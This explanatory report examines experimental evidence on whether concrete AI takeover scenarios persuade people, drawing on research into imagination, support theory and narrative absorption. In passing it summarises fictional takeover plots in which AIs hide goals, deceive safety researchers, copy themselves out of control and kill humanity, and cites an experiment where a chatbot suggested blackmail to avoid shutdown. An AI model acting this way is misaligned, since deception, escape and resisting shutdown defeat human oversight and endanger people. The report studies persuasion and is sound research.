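# Do concrete AI takeover scenarios persuade people? The experimental evidence

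## The question, the kinds of concreteness and the outcomes measured

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently deprive humans of power over their own future. They make the case in two ways. An abstract argument reasons from general premises: companies are building systems more capable than people, and nobody knows how to give such systems reliable goals, so humans may lose control. A takeover scenario describes specific steps by which AI systems gain decisive control over humans or kill them. Quite a few experiments bear on whether scenarios persuade people more than abstract arguments do, but nobody appears to have published the most direct one, a randomized test that gives one group an abstract argument for AI takeover and another group a concrete scenario that matches it in every other respect.

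### The demand for a mechanism

AI Impacts, which surveys experts about the future of AI, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of those who responded said 5 percent or more. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam and one of the survey's 2,778 participants, later regretted taking part. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey speculated about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and left unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and doubted that most respondents to such surveys analyze the risk carefully. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher,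 answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

Investors and journalists make much the same complaint as van Erven. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, reports an AI investor's complaint that "the doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It answered with general routes, such as new weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but gave no sequence of events. Coxon himself wrote that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", in a post that appears in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

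The demand for a mechanism mixes a point about evidence with a point about audiences. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, and that a warning with few details gives them little to test. The point about audiences is that people do not take a danger seriously until they can picture how it would happen, so even a true warning will fail to persuade them if it lacks a mechanism. Experiments can test this claim about audiences.

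Advocates have reasons for staying vague. Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, notes that publishing a convincing recipe for extinction would be dangerous. He adds that, by definition, no route a human can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. A written scenario can therefore only stand in for whatever a far more capable system would do.

### Two scenarios

Some advocates have written concrete scenarios anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027 in 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its research. One of them, Agent-4, develops goals of its own and hides them. Safety researchers find signs of deception, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal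 to itself. The successor becomes a trusted adviser across the American government and uses a peace deal to hide a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. Robot factories spread around the world. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

The authors explain that they went into such detail because the project would have lost much of its value if they had merely claimed that a superior intelligence would find some way to win. They say that they aim for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not an exhortation.

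Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined both approaches in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The first part argues in general terms that superhuman AI would be lethal, and the second tells the story of an AI named Sable. As Scott Alexander summarizes the plot on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Sable smuggles copies of itself out of its developer's control, pays for computing power with stolen cryptocurrency and releases a virus that causes cancer. Desperate people then give it more and more computers to search for cures. *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares included the story because some people find the danger much more real once they vividly imagine one path to ruin.

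Others qualify the claim about audiences less. A post by Manuel on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends AI 2027 especially to newcomers and skeptics. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, has turned from industry news to narrative videos, some of them about takeover. He says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". One of his videos, on an Anthropic experiment, did poorly at first, then drew 10 million views after he replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder". This is evidence about what people click on, but not about whether the video changed their beliefs.

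### Whether a scenario persuades and whether it should

A scenario can change people's minds without giving them a good reason to change them. Detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 35 percent (0.9^10). Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing in *Resources for Part II* that their story is not a prediction and that a few plausible choices are enough to make a particular path very improbable. They reply that many paths lead to the same end and that their case rests on the general arguments. They call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the real future would contain odd details that readers would refuse to believe.

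The defense has not convinced critics. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers parables and a fictional AI when it should offer testable evidence. Alexander, a broadly sympathetic co-author of AI 2027, complains that each dramatic twist in the Sable story gives readers another chance to find it crazy. Concrete steps do at least give critics specific claims to examine. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the bioweapon step is far from sure to succeed, because the defenders in such a world would also have extraordinary technology.

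Experiments on persuasion cannot show how likely AI takeover is, because that doesn't depend on whether readers find the scenarios convincing or laughable.

### Five things that "concrete" can mean

"AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe" is an abstract message. A writer can make it concrete in at least five ways.

| What becomes concrete | The message in one sentence |
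|---|---|
| Causal steps | An AI system copies itself to rented servers, pays a laboratory to make a virus and releases it. |
| Story form | The night engineer noticed the strange file transfers, decided to report them in the morning, and woke to find that the system had locked her out. |
| An identifiable victim | Maria Keller, a 34-year-old nurse with two small sons, would be among the people whom an uncontrolled AI system killed. |
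| Closeness to the reader's life | An AI system that escapes control could cut off the water and power in your town before your children finish school. |
| A real event | In an experiment by Anthropic, a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to stop people from shutting it down. |

Causal steps supply the mechanism that van Erven missed, and a numbered list can present them without characters. Story form adds characters who want something and a plot that keeps the reader waiting for the outcome. The sentence about the nurse names one person instead of giving a total, but it doesn't explain how she would die. Closeness can mean that a scenario is near the reader in place or time, or that it involves their own job and family.

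Unlike the other examples, the chatbot experiment that The Philadelphia Inquirer describes really happened. It is also much smaller than the danger it illustrates. No AI takeover has occurred, so comparing a real incident with a hypothetical takeover varies the size of the harm as well as whether it happened.

Causal steps matter most to the dispute over mechanisms. A concrete scenario in this sense names particular events in causal order, with or without characters and a plot. Published scenarios rarely isolate causal steps from other kinds of concreteness. AI 2027 has dated steps, a near setting and some drama, though hardly any individual victims. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video changed the book's story. The video dropped plot points for simplicity and moved Sable's abilities closer to those of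 current AI systems. If the video convinced more people than the book, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Similarly, an experiment from research on charitable giving in which a named child raises more donations than a statistic is evidence about identifiable victims, but only indirect evidence about whether a chain of steps makes AI takeover seem more likely.

### Outcomes

Perceived likelihood is the probability or rating that a person gives to an AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured it among people who came to hear Soares discuss his book at Harvard. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

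Concern is how worried a person says they are. It can rise while perceived likelihood stays the same, as when a vivid account frightens someone who still puts the chance at one in a hundred. Policy support is stated approval of a measure such as regulation, mandatory testing or a pause in development. People can support mandatory testing because they fear for their jobs or privacy, without thinking about extinction. Willingness to act covers actions such as signing a petition, giving money or calling a legislator. Some researchers ask only about intentions, which respondents can state without giving up time or money, and others record what people do.

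These outcomes can differ within the same group of people. At the Harvard event, 93 percent of attendees agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or higher. Rankings measure something else, because people can rank a danger last and still worry about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

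A person can find a scenario plausible without believing it. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a self-described skeptic writing for The American Conservative asked a chatbot how AI could cause extinction and judged a few of its answers "scarily plausible", but the article's subheading is "I'm not convinced (yet)."

### Designs

In a randomized comparison, chance decides who receives which message, so the groups are alike on average in everything else. Researchers can therefore attribute a difference between the groups to the message if it is larger than chance would produce. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment of this type on a related topic. Respondents imagined that their company's largest AI model had subjective experience and rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). Support differed significantly among a control version,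 a version with safeguards and a version without. A control group also lets researchers identify backlash, which is a measured move away from the message's position and not just a lack of effect. If two messages differ in several ways, randomization cannot show which difference caused the effect. It also cannot show that an effect lasts unless the researchers question people again later.

Kestin and Soares used a pre-post design, in which the same people answer the same question before and after a message. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then led a conversation of about 35 minutes in which he raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, out of roughly 180 attendees, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Without a control group, it is hard to say how much of that rise was due to the arguments.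 Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates afterward. The study is of little help in comparing arguments with scenarios, because everyone attended the same event.

Campaigns often test their messages in other ways. In a MaxDiff survey, people see small sets of messages and repeatedly pick the most and least compelling. This produces a fine-grained ranking but does not measure any change in belief, so even the top message may not change anyone's mind. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to rate a speech or video moment by moment. This can show where ratings fall, but not what the audience will think the next day or what it would have thought without the speech or video.

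### Comparing effects measured on different scales

One study may use a 0–10 scale of worry and another a percentage, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10, with an average of 5 and an SD of 2. If the answers form a bell curve, about two thirds lie between 3 and 7. If a similar group reads a takeover scenario and averages 5.4, the effect is (5.4 − 5) / 2 = 0.2 SD. The average reader of the scenario is then more worried than about 58 percent of the people who did not read it.

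The size of a percentage-point shift in standard deviations (SD) depends on how much people's initial estimates vary. A rise of 6 percentage points, close to the one at Harvard, equals 0.24 SD if those estimates have an SD of 25 points and 0.4 SD if they have an SD of 15. An average effect of 0.2 SD may come from a small shift in everybody or a large shift in a few people.

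## How imagining or explaining an event changes its perceived likelihood

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to imagine an event, or to explain how it could come about, and then to judge how likely it is. Imagining or explaining the event usually raises their estimate. The events were mostly ordinary, such as an election result or an illness, and participants usually did the imagining themselves instead of reading someone else's account. The results bear on the idea behind takeover scenarios, that people more readily believe what they can picture, but none of the experiments compared a scenario with an abstract argument.

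### How a causal account could raise perceived likelihood

Suppose a reader who has heard only that AI systems might escape human control reads a scenario in which one copies itself to rented servers, earns money online and pays a laboratory to make a virus. To follow the scenario, she works out how each step leads to the next, and while reading she treats the outcome as something that happens. When a pollster later asks her how likely an AI catastrophe is, she recalls the scenario quickly, before she thinks of other futures. She gives less attention to the future in which an engineer notices the copying and shuts the system down, because she has not worked through it.

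Psychologists call this reliance on what comes to mind easily the availability heuristic. In a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) of related research, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) describe it as judging by how easy something feels. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1973, partly through a question about letters. People tend to think that more words begin with a letter such as K than have it as their third letter, because words that begin with K are easier to recall. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication from 2016 with about 2,900 participants and an effect of 0.50 standard deviations. This is solid evidence that people mistake ease for frequency, but weaker evidence about scenarios, because people know thousands of words but have no experience of an AI takeover.

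In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments on imagining and explaining and argued that both tasks make people temporarily assume the event is real and check how well it fits what they know. He thought any task that requires this assumption is enough to raise confidence in the event and lower confidence in the alternatives. The assumption changes how people frame the problem, weigh evidence and look for further information. Someone working out how an AI takeover would happen may read a report of a chatbot deceiving its testers as an early sign, when she would otherwise have called it a software fault.

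The two explanations lead to different advice for a writer. If an event seems more likely because it is easy to imagine, the scenario has to be simple to picture. If Koehler is right, even a dull account should raise perceived likelihood, provided that readers accept the premise while they read. Readers who object at every step never make the temporary assumption, though absorption in the story (narrative transportation) may help stop them from objecting. Koehler's explanation also implies that an equally detailed account of how people keep AI under control should undo much of the gain, because it makes readers consider the alternative they had neglected.

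### Elections, arrests and cable television

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season, but predictions of its win-loss record showed no such effect.

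Carroll compared people who imagined opposite outcomes. The difference between the groups may combine a rise in perceived likelihood in one with a fall in the other, so it does not show how much imagining an event changes its perceived likelihood compared with imagining nothing. A campaigner would need that comparison to know what a scenario adds.

Carroll also tested whether explaining how an event came about adds to the effect of imagining it, which bears on the demand for a mechanism. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and they credited the causal connections that people form as they explain. Carroll therefore asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it. In both experiments, their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. This suggests that imagining the outcome is enough, though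 samples of this size could easily miss a modest extra effect of explaining it. The students also already knew how a candidate wins an election, so explaining it taught them nothing. Many people have no idea how an AI could take over, and an explanation may give them the only picture of it they have.

In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) reports that in both cases participants came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. The arrest result is more useful here because wishful thinking cannot explain it, and an AI catastrophe is also something people would rather not believe in.

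The same researchers also measured behavior, and found that homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying a cable television service were more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance. Few experiments in this literature measure a choice that costs participants money. But imagining the service may make people want it without changing how likely they think they are to buy it. A takeover scenario would instead have to make people pay or act to prevent what they imagined.

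Later studies extend the basic finding. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, found that people believe more strongly that an uncertain event will happen in their own lives after imagining it repeatedly. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists a study of a more public danger, COVID-19, in which imagining a personalized scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission only among older adults. Because the effect can differ by age group, averages should be interpreted with caution.

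People who read a scenario are given an explanation, whereas people in the laboratory task have to invent one. The psychologists Tešić and Hahn, summarizing earlier research, report that providing people with an explanation for an event also consistently increases their confidence in it, which makes the laboratory results more relevant to written scenarios. They also report that people find simple explanations easier to believe. That finding does not favor long scenarios, because a story in ten steps is not a simple explanation.

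Concrete wording might also, by itself, suggest to readers that an event is likely. According to construal level theory, people think concretely about near things and abstractly about remote ones, including unlikely events. Wakslak and colleagues reported in 2006, from seven experiments, that people think about unlikely events more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events*, closely repeated the work with samples of 115 and 120 people and did not find the effect. Nobody appears to have closely repeated the Carter and Ford experiment or the cable television experiment with a large sample and an analysis fixed in advance. Many studies agree that imagining or explaining an event changes its perceived likelihood, but most of the early ones come from a period when small samples were normal.

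### When the event is hard to picture

The events so far were all easy to imagine, so Sherman and colleagues asked what happens when people struggle or fail to imagine an event. They used a disease because the same illness can be easy or hard to picture depending on the symptoms listed. Most people can easily picture a headache or sore muscles, but an inflamed liver is hard to picture. Imagining the disease made participants think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when they were hard to picture.

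This reversal is consistent with the availability heuristic, since people who struggle to picture an event take the difficulty as a sign that it is unlikely. An experiment on self-judgment found the same pattern. Participants asked to recall 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than participants asked to recall 12 occasions when they had been unassertive. Twelve examples are hard to come up with, and that difficulty influenced the ratings more than the examples did. The difficulty no longer had this effect when the experimenters gave participants another reason for it.

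Later researchers partly replicated the disease experiment with undergraduates. Imagining symptoms again changed how vulnerable the students felt to a fictitious disease. But when the symptoms were presented as those of AIDS, which the students already knew about, the results differed between men and women. Men felt more vulnerable after imagining the symptoms than after reading them, while women's sense of vulnerability rose when they only read them. How easy the symptoms were to picture seems to have mattered less for a disease people already had opinions about.

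The reversal can weaken both abstract arguments and concrete scenarios about AI. An abstract argument leaves the audience to imagine the details, and people who try to work out how software could kill everyone may fail. If they treat that failure as evidence, the argument has made the danger seem less likely. Axios' question about how exactly AI would kill us all could come from this experience. A written scenario spares readers the effort, which is the best psychological argument for writing one. But if its steps involve machines that nobody has seen or motives that nobody can picture, readers face the same difficulty and can blame the story for it.

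The experiment on assertiveness suggests a possible remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares warn their readers that the real future would contain odd details. Such a warning gives readers an explanation for the strangeness other than improbability, so it might stop them from treating the strangeness as evidence against the risk, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Ease of imagining is probably not the main influence on whether people believe an event will happen. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues report that belief in a future event depends largely on how well it fits what people know about their own lives and goals, and less on the quality of the mental image or how easily it forms. They studied personal events. If the same ordering holds for public dangers, even a very clear scenario will be hard to believe for readers whose lives contain nothing like it.

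### Support theory and the naming of routes

Tversky and Koehler offered a mathematical account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. A person who compares two hypotheses, A and B, judges the probability of A by its share of the total:

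P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Suppose A is "an AI catastrophe happens this century" and B is "no AI catastrophe happens this century". A message can raise the judged probability of A by increasing s(A) or decreasing s(B).

Naming the ways A could come about, which psychologists call unpacking, can increase s(A). "Death from natural causes" covers heart disease, cancer and many other causes, but people who read the phrase do not think of them all. If A consists of the routes A1 and A2, then under the theory s(A) is at most s(A1) + s(A2), because naming a route reminds people of it or makes it more prominent. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking A raised A's judged probability and that unpacking B lowered it. Critics of takeover scenarios could use the second result by listing the ways people might notice and stop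 a dangerous system.

Karmarkar (2022) summarizes later studies in which listing an outcome's possible causes generally made it seem more likely. Participants judged patients more likely to survive when experimenters listed ways that could happen, and researchers found similar effects for product failures, financial audits and trial verdicts. The medical case is fairly similar to listing ways an AI takeover could happen, although doctors know a good deal about how patients survive.

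The theory has a technical weakness with unfamiliar subjects. By the formula, the judged probabilities of A and B must add up to 1. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions under which they add up to less. For example, they asked some people how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others the reverse. Most people know little about either, and the average answers summed to less than 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some sums above 1 and others below. People may know just as little about AI takeover, so asking how likely a takeover is could imply a different probability than asking how likely humans are to stay in control. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

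People can come to see a detailed account as more probable even though its actual probability has not changed. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people sometimes rate a combination of two events as more likely than one of them alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, because a combination of events cannot be more likely than either event in it.

### Typical and atypical routes

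Ten years after support theory appeared, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues challenged its most relevant prediction for this report in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. They varied whether the examples in a description were typical of its category. Typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, and atypical ones lowered it. For example, people judged death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease to be less likely than death from a disease, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

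Sloman and colleagues explained this by how people interpret a category. Someone who reads "a disease" immediately thinks of common killers such as heart disease and cancer, so naming them would add nothing. A list of less typical diseases draws attention away from them, and ending the list with "or any other disease" does not bring it back. The longer description therefore has less support than "a disease" alone.

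Part of the disagreement comes from two ways of measuring perceived likelihood. In one, people judge each route separately and the researcher adds up their answers. The total often exceeds the probability people give to the whole. In the other, people make a single judgment of a description that lists a few routes and ends with a catch-all. The less encouraging results of Sloman and colleagues concern single judgments, and they are more relevant to takeover scenarios because readers of a scenario also make a single judgment.

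Suppose there is a reader for whom "AI catastrophe" has a support of 10 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 90. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| What the message adds | s(A) | s(B) | Judged probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| A typical route, as support theory predicts | 15 | 90 | about 14% |
| A typical route, as Sloman and colleagues found | 10 | 90 | 10% |
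| An atypical route, as Sloman and colleagues found | 6 | 90 | about 6% |
| Ways in which people prevent it | 10 | 110 | about 8% |

Under support theory, the typical route gives an estimate of 15 / (15 + 90), or about 14 percent, and the atypical route gives 6 / (6 + 90), or about 6 percent. A writer who picks the atypical route could leave the reader with less than half the estimate that the typical one would have produced. The gain also depends on the reader's starting estimate. A reader with 50 units of support on each side starts at 50 percent, close to the average in Soares's Harvard audience before he spoke, and the same 5 extra units would raise that estimate only to about 52 percent.

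### Familiar and exotic takeover routes

Support theory predicts that describing a familiar route to takeover will raise its perceived likelihood, while the findings on typical examples suggest that it will have no effect. A cyberattack that shuts down power stations is probably familiar to most adults, because they have read about hackers for years. An exotic route, such as the cancer virus in the story of Sable, could lower perceived likelihood because it is hard to picture, like the inflamed liver, and because it may push simpler dangers out of mind, as cirrhosis may have done on the list of diseases. Alexander's complaint about the story's twists fits both explanations.

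A familiar route also has a drawback, because people who know a danger often know the defense against it. If a story about hacking reminds readers of backups and security teams, it raises s(B) along with s(A). With invented figures of 15 for s(A) and 120 for s(B), the judged probability is about 11 percent, barely above the starting point. Buterin's objection to the bioweapon step in AI 2027 is a sophisticated version of this argument.

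Nobody appears to have measured which routes come to mind when people hear "AI takeover". Decades of films may have made armed robots the typical case for a general audience, while a security analyst might find a quiet route through political influence, like the one that fills much of AI 2027, more realistic. Because what seems typical depends on what a person has read and seen, the same step in a scenario could make takeover seem more likely to someone who works on AI and less likely to someone who doesn't.

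## How absorption in a story changes beliefs

Novelists deal with readers who might object at every step by making them want to know what happens next. Psychologists call the resulting absorption narrative transportation, and have tested whether it changes what people believe about the real world. The best-known experiments used stories about a murder and about a boy and his dog, so their results may not fully apply to AI takeover scenarios.

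### What the transportation scale measures

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe transportation as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all converge on the events of a story. They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveler who goes some distance from home, loses access to parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. A transported reader may fail to notice someone entering the room, or to think of facts that contradict the story. Someone weighing an argument, by contrast, draws on her own knowledge and opinions to judge it.

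Green and Brock suggest three ways in which this state could change beliefs. Absorbed readers may argue less with a story's claims because they are reluctant to stop and examine them. A story may also feel like direct experience, which shapes attitudes strongly. Finally, readers grow fond of the characters and may give more weight to what those characters feel and believe. AI 2027 is poorly suited to this third way, since most of its actors are companies, governments and machines.

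On the transportation scale, readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, so totals run from 15 to 105. The statements cover whether readers could easily picture the events, whether the story affected them emotionally, whether their minds wandered and whether they wanted to learn how it ended. Four are about how vividly readers imagined particular characters or objects. Two others are about whether the events are relevant to the reader's everyday life and whether they have changed it. The scale therefore measures personal relevance as well as absorption, which matters for the experiments on distant risks below.

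### A murder, a boy and a dog

In the first of Green and Brock's experiments, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. They then estimated how often people die in stabbings in the United States and at malls in Ohio. Students with above-average transportation scores gave higher estimates than the rest. The difference appeared again, at about 0.3 SD, in an experiment with 274 students. The account contains no claim that such murders are common, so absorbed readers seem to have drawn that conclusion themselves. Of all the results on transportation, this one comes closest to measuring how likely people think a catastrophe is.

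The students were not assigned to become absorbed, however, so their absorption may not have caused their beliefs. People who frighten easily, for example, might both become absorbed in a murder story and expect more murders. Green and Brock tested whether existing beliefs predicted absorption in another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, though some other trait still could have.

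Green and Brock therefore tried to control absorption directly. They used "Two Were Left", a short tale about an Inuit boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe. Each could kill the other for food, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read the tale normally. Others had to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader, a child of nine or ten, which lowered the average transportation score from 63.8 to 59.0. Afterward everyone rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale. Normal readers averaged 4.86 and those looking for difficult words averaged 4.65, while 135 students who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50. Reading normally moved beliefs by about 0.6 standard deviations, and looking for difficult words reduced that effect by about half.

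This is better evidence that absorption causes belief change, but the readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, though it was still significant when they adjusted for a second measure of comprehension.

The evidence on counterarguing is weaker. After 69 readers finished the murder story, Green and Brock asked them to go back and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. Highly transported readers circled about 4 on average, and the others about 11. Because the circling came afterward, it is only an indirect measure of the objections readers had while reading. The sample was also too small to show whether fewer objections explained the change in beliefs. And noticing false notes could have kept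 readers from becoming absorbed, rather than absorption causing them to notice fewer.

Calling the story fiction made little difference. Green and Brock presented the murder as a newspaper report, a short story or a physician's dream, and readers were about equally absorbed and persuaded in each case. Many forgot which label they had seen, which could explain the result. But in the experiment with the boy and the dog, students had to confirm the label before reading and nearly all remembered it, yet the story still had the same effect whether it was labeled fact or fiction.

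This may be somewhat encouraging for writers of takeover scenarios, who have no true account to offer. But the comparison is only partly fair. Everyone knows that malls and murderers exist, even when a story about them is labeled fiction, whereas skeptics of AI takeover doubt that a machine with the necessary abilities will exist.

### When a story stops being believable

*Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) offers a theory of why readers accept some impossible things in stories and reject others. As people read or watch, they build a mental model of the setting, the characters and what has happened so far, and they try to fit each new event into it. They feel absorbed when this goes smoothly, and an event that does not fit interrupts their absorption.

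Perceived realism has two parts in this theory. External realism is how well the story matches the actual world, and narrative realism is how well the story's events fit together. Yoda, the old master in the *Star Wars* films, can fight with a sword made of light because such swords belong to his world, but a handgun would look wrong in his hand. A mismatch disrupts the story when the story doesn't explain it. For example, a police officer in 1960s East Berlin who answers a cell phone would seem unrealistic, unless the audience learns that she works for a secret agency with technology decades ahead of its time.

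The theory also predicts that audiences notice realism mainly when it fails, and that they then begin to object, become less absorbed, and afterward judge the whole story less realistic. Busselle and Bilandzic ran no experiment of their own, but they cite experiments in which people read more slowly when a detail contradicted an earlier one, as when a vegetarian character ate a cheeseburger. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed. That correlation fits the theory, but absorption may also make a story seem more realistic.

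A writer who wants to keep readers absorbed in a takeover scenario should therefore explain the points where an ordinary person would expect it to fail. If the AI copies itself to outside computers, readers will wonder why nobody noticed, and a sentence about the company's overworked security team may be enough to keep them reading. Explaining the causal steps can thus keep readers absorbed as well as answer critics. It helps to put the explanation before the surprising event, so that readers don't have to stop and wonder how it could happen.

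A takeover story may absorb readers and still not change their beliefs. Fans of science fiction accept faster-than-light travel for the length of a film without expecting it in real life. If readers treat a takeover story as science fiction, they can judge it by the rules of that genre, find it coherent and finish it with the same estimate of the risk as before. In Busselle and Bilandzic's terms, such a story has narrative realism without external realism.

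They also suggest that some people look for flaws from the start because they dislike the genre, and that viewers of a very frightening film may criticize it to protect themselves. If so, a takeover scenario that ends with everyone dead could give readers a motive to look for mistakes earlier in the story. These are predictions, not findings.

### Stories compared with other messages

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (2014) is the largest synthesis of this research up to 2014, a meta-analysis of 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles. According to a summary on the blog OnFiction (2014), greater absorption was linked to traits including familiarity with the genre, attention to the story, higher education and being female. The sex difference may depend on the story, since Green and Brock found that women were more absorbed than men in the murder story but not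 in the one about the boy and his dog. Familiarity with the genre is the most relevant trait for takeover scenarios, because it suggests that people who already read science fiction will be absorbed most easily.

A meta-analysis of absorption does not settle whether a story persuades better than an argument. Absorbed readers could change their minds more than bored readers of the same story, and a plain argument on the same subject could still change just as many minds. Green and Brock thought that an argument might even persuade more at first, because it states its conclusion openly, but they expected beliefs formed through a story to last longer because they rest on both feeling and thought.

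They could not test this in their own experiments because they measured every belief in the same session as the reading. They pointed to a 1980 experiment in which descriptions that evoked images had more influence after a delay than immediately. Green and Appel (2024) were still cautious in their review, writing that a story changes people "at least temporarily". A campaign for AI regulation would need effects that last for months, and the experiments on transportation described here offer no evidence on whether they last that long.

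### Writing a story about one's own life

Two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) come closer to the case of AI takeover, because they concern dangers that most participants had never experienced. The researchers built a program that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. The program uses her answers to write an opening, and she continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, the program suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

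One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Some participants used the program to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other experiment, with 894 people, some used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. The remaining participants in each experiment were randomly assigned to one of two comparison groups. One group read a ready-made vignette. In the first experiment it was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, and in the second it was about a satellite attack. The other group used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

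Ashkinaze and colleagues measured policy attitudes, such as support for spending, and psychological closeness, meaning how concrete and personally relevant the issue felt to participants. Effects in the table are in standard deviations (SD), and the last column is the second column of figures minus the first.

| Topic and outcome | Writing about the risk, against the vignette | Writing about the risk, against unrelated writing | Vignette against unrelated writing, by subtraction |
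|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Science funding, attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.06 |
| Satellite security, closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Satellite security, attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

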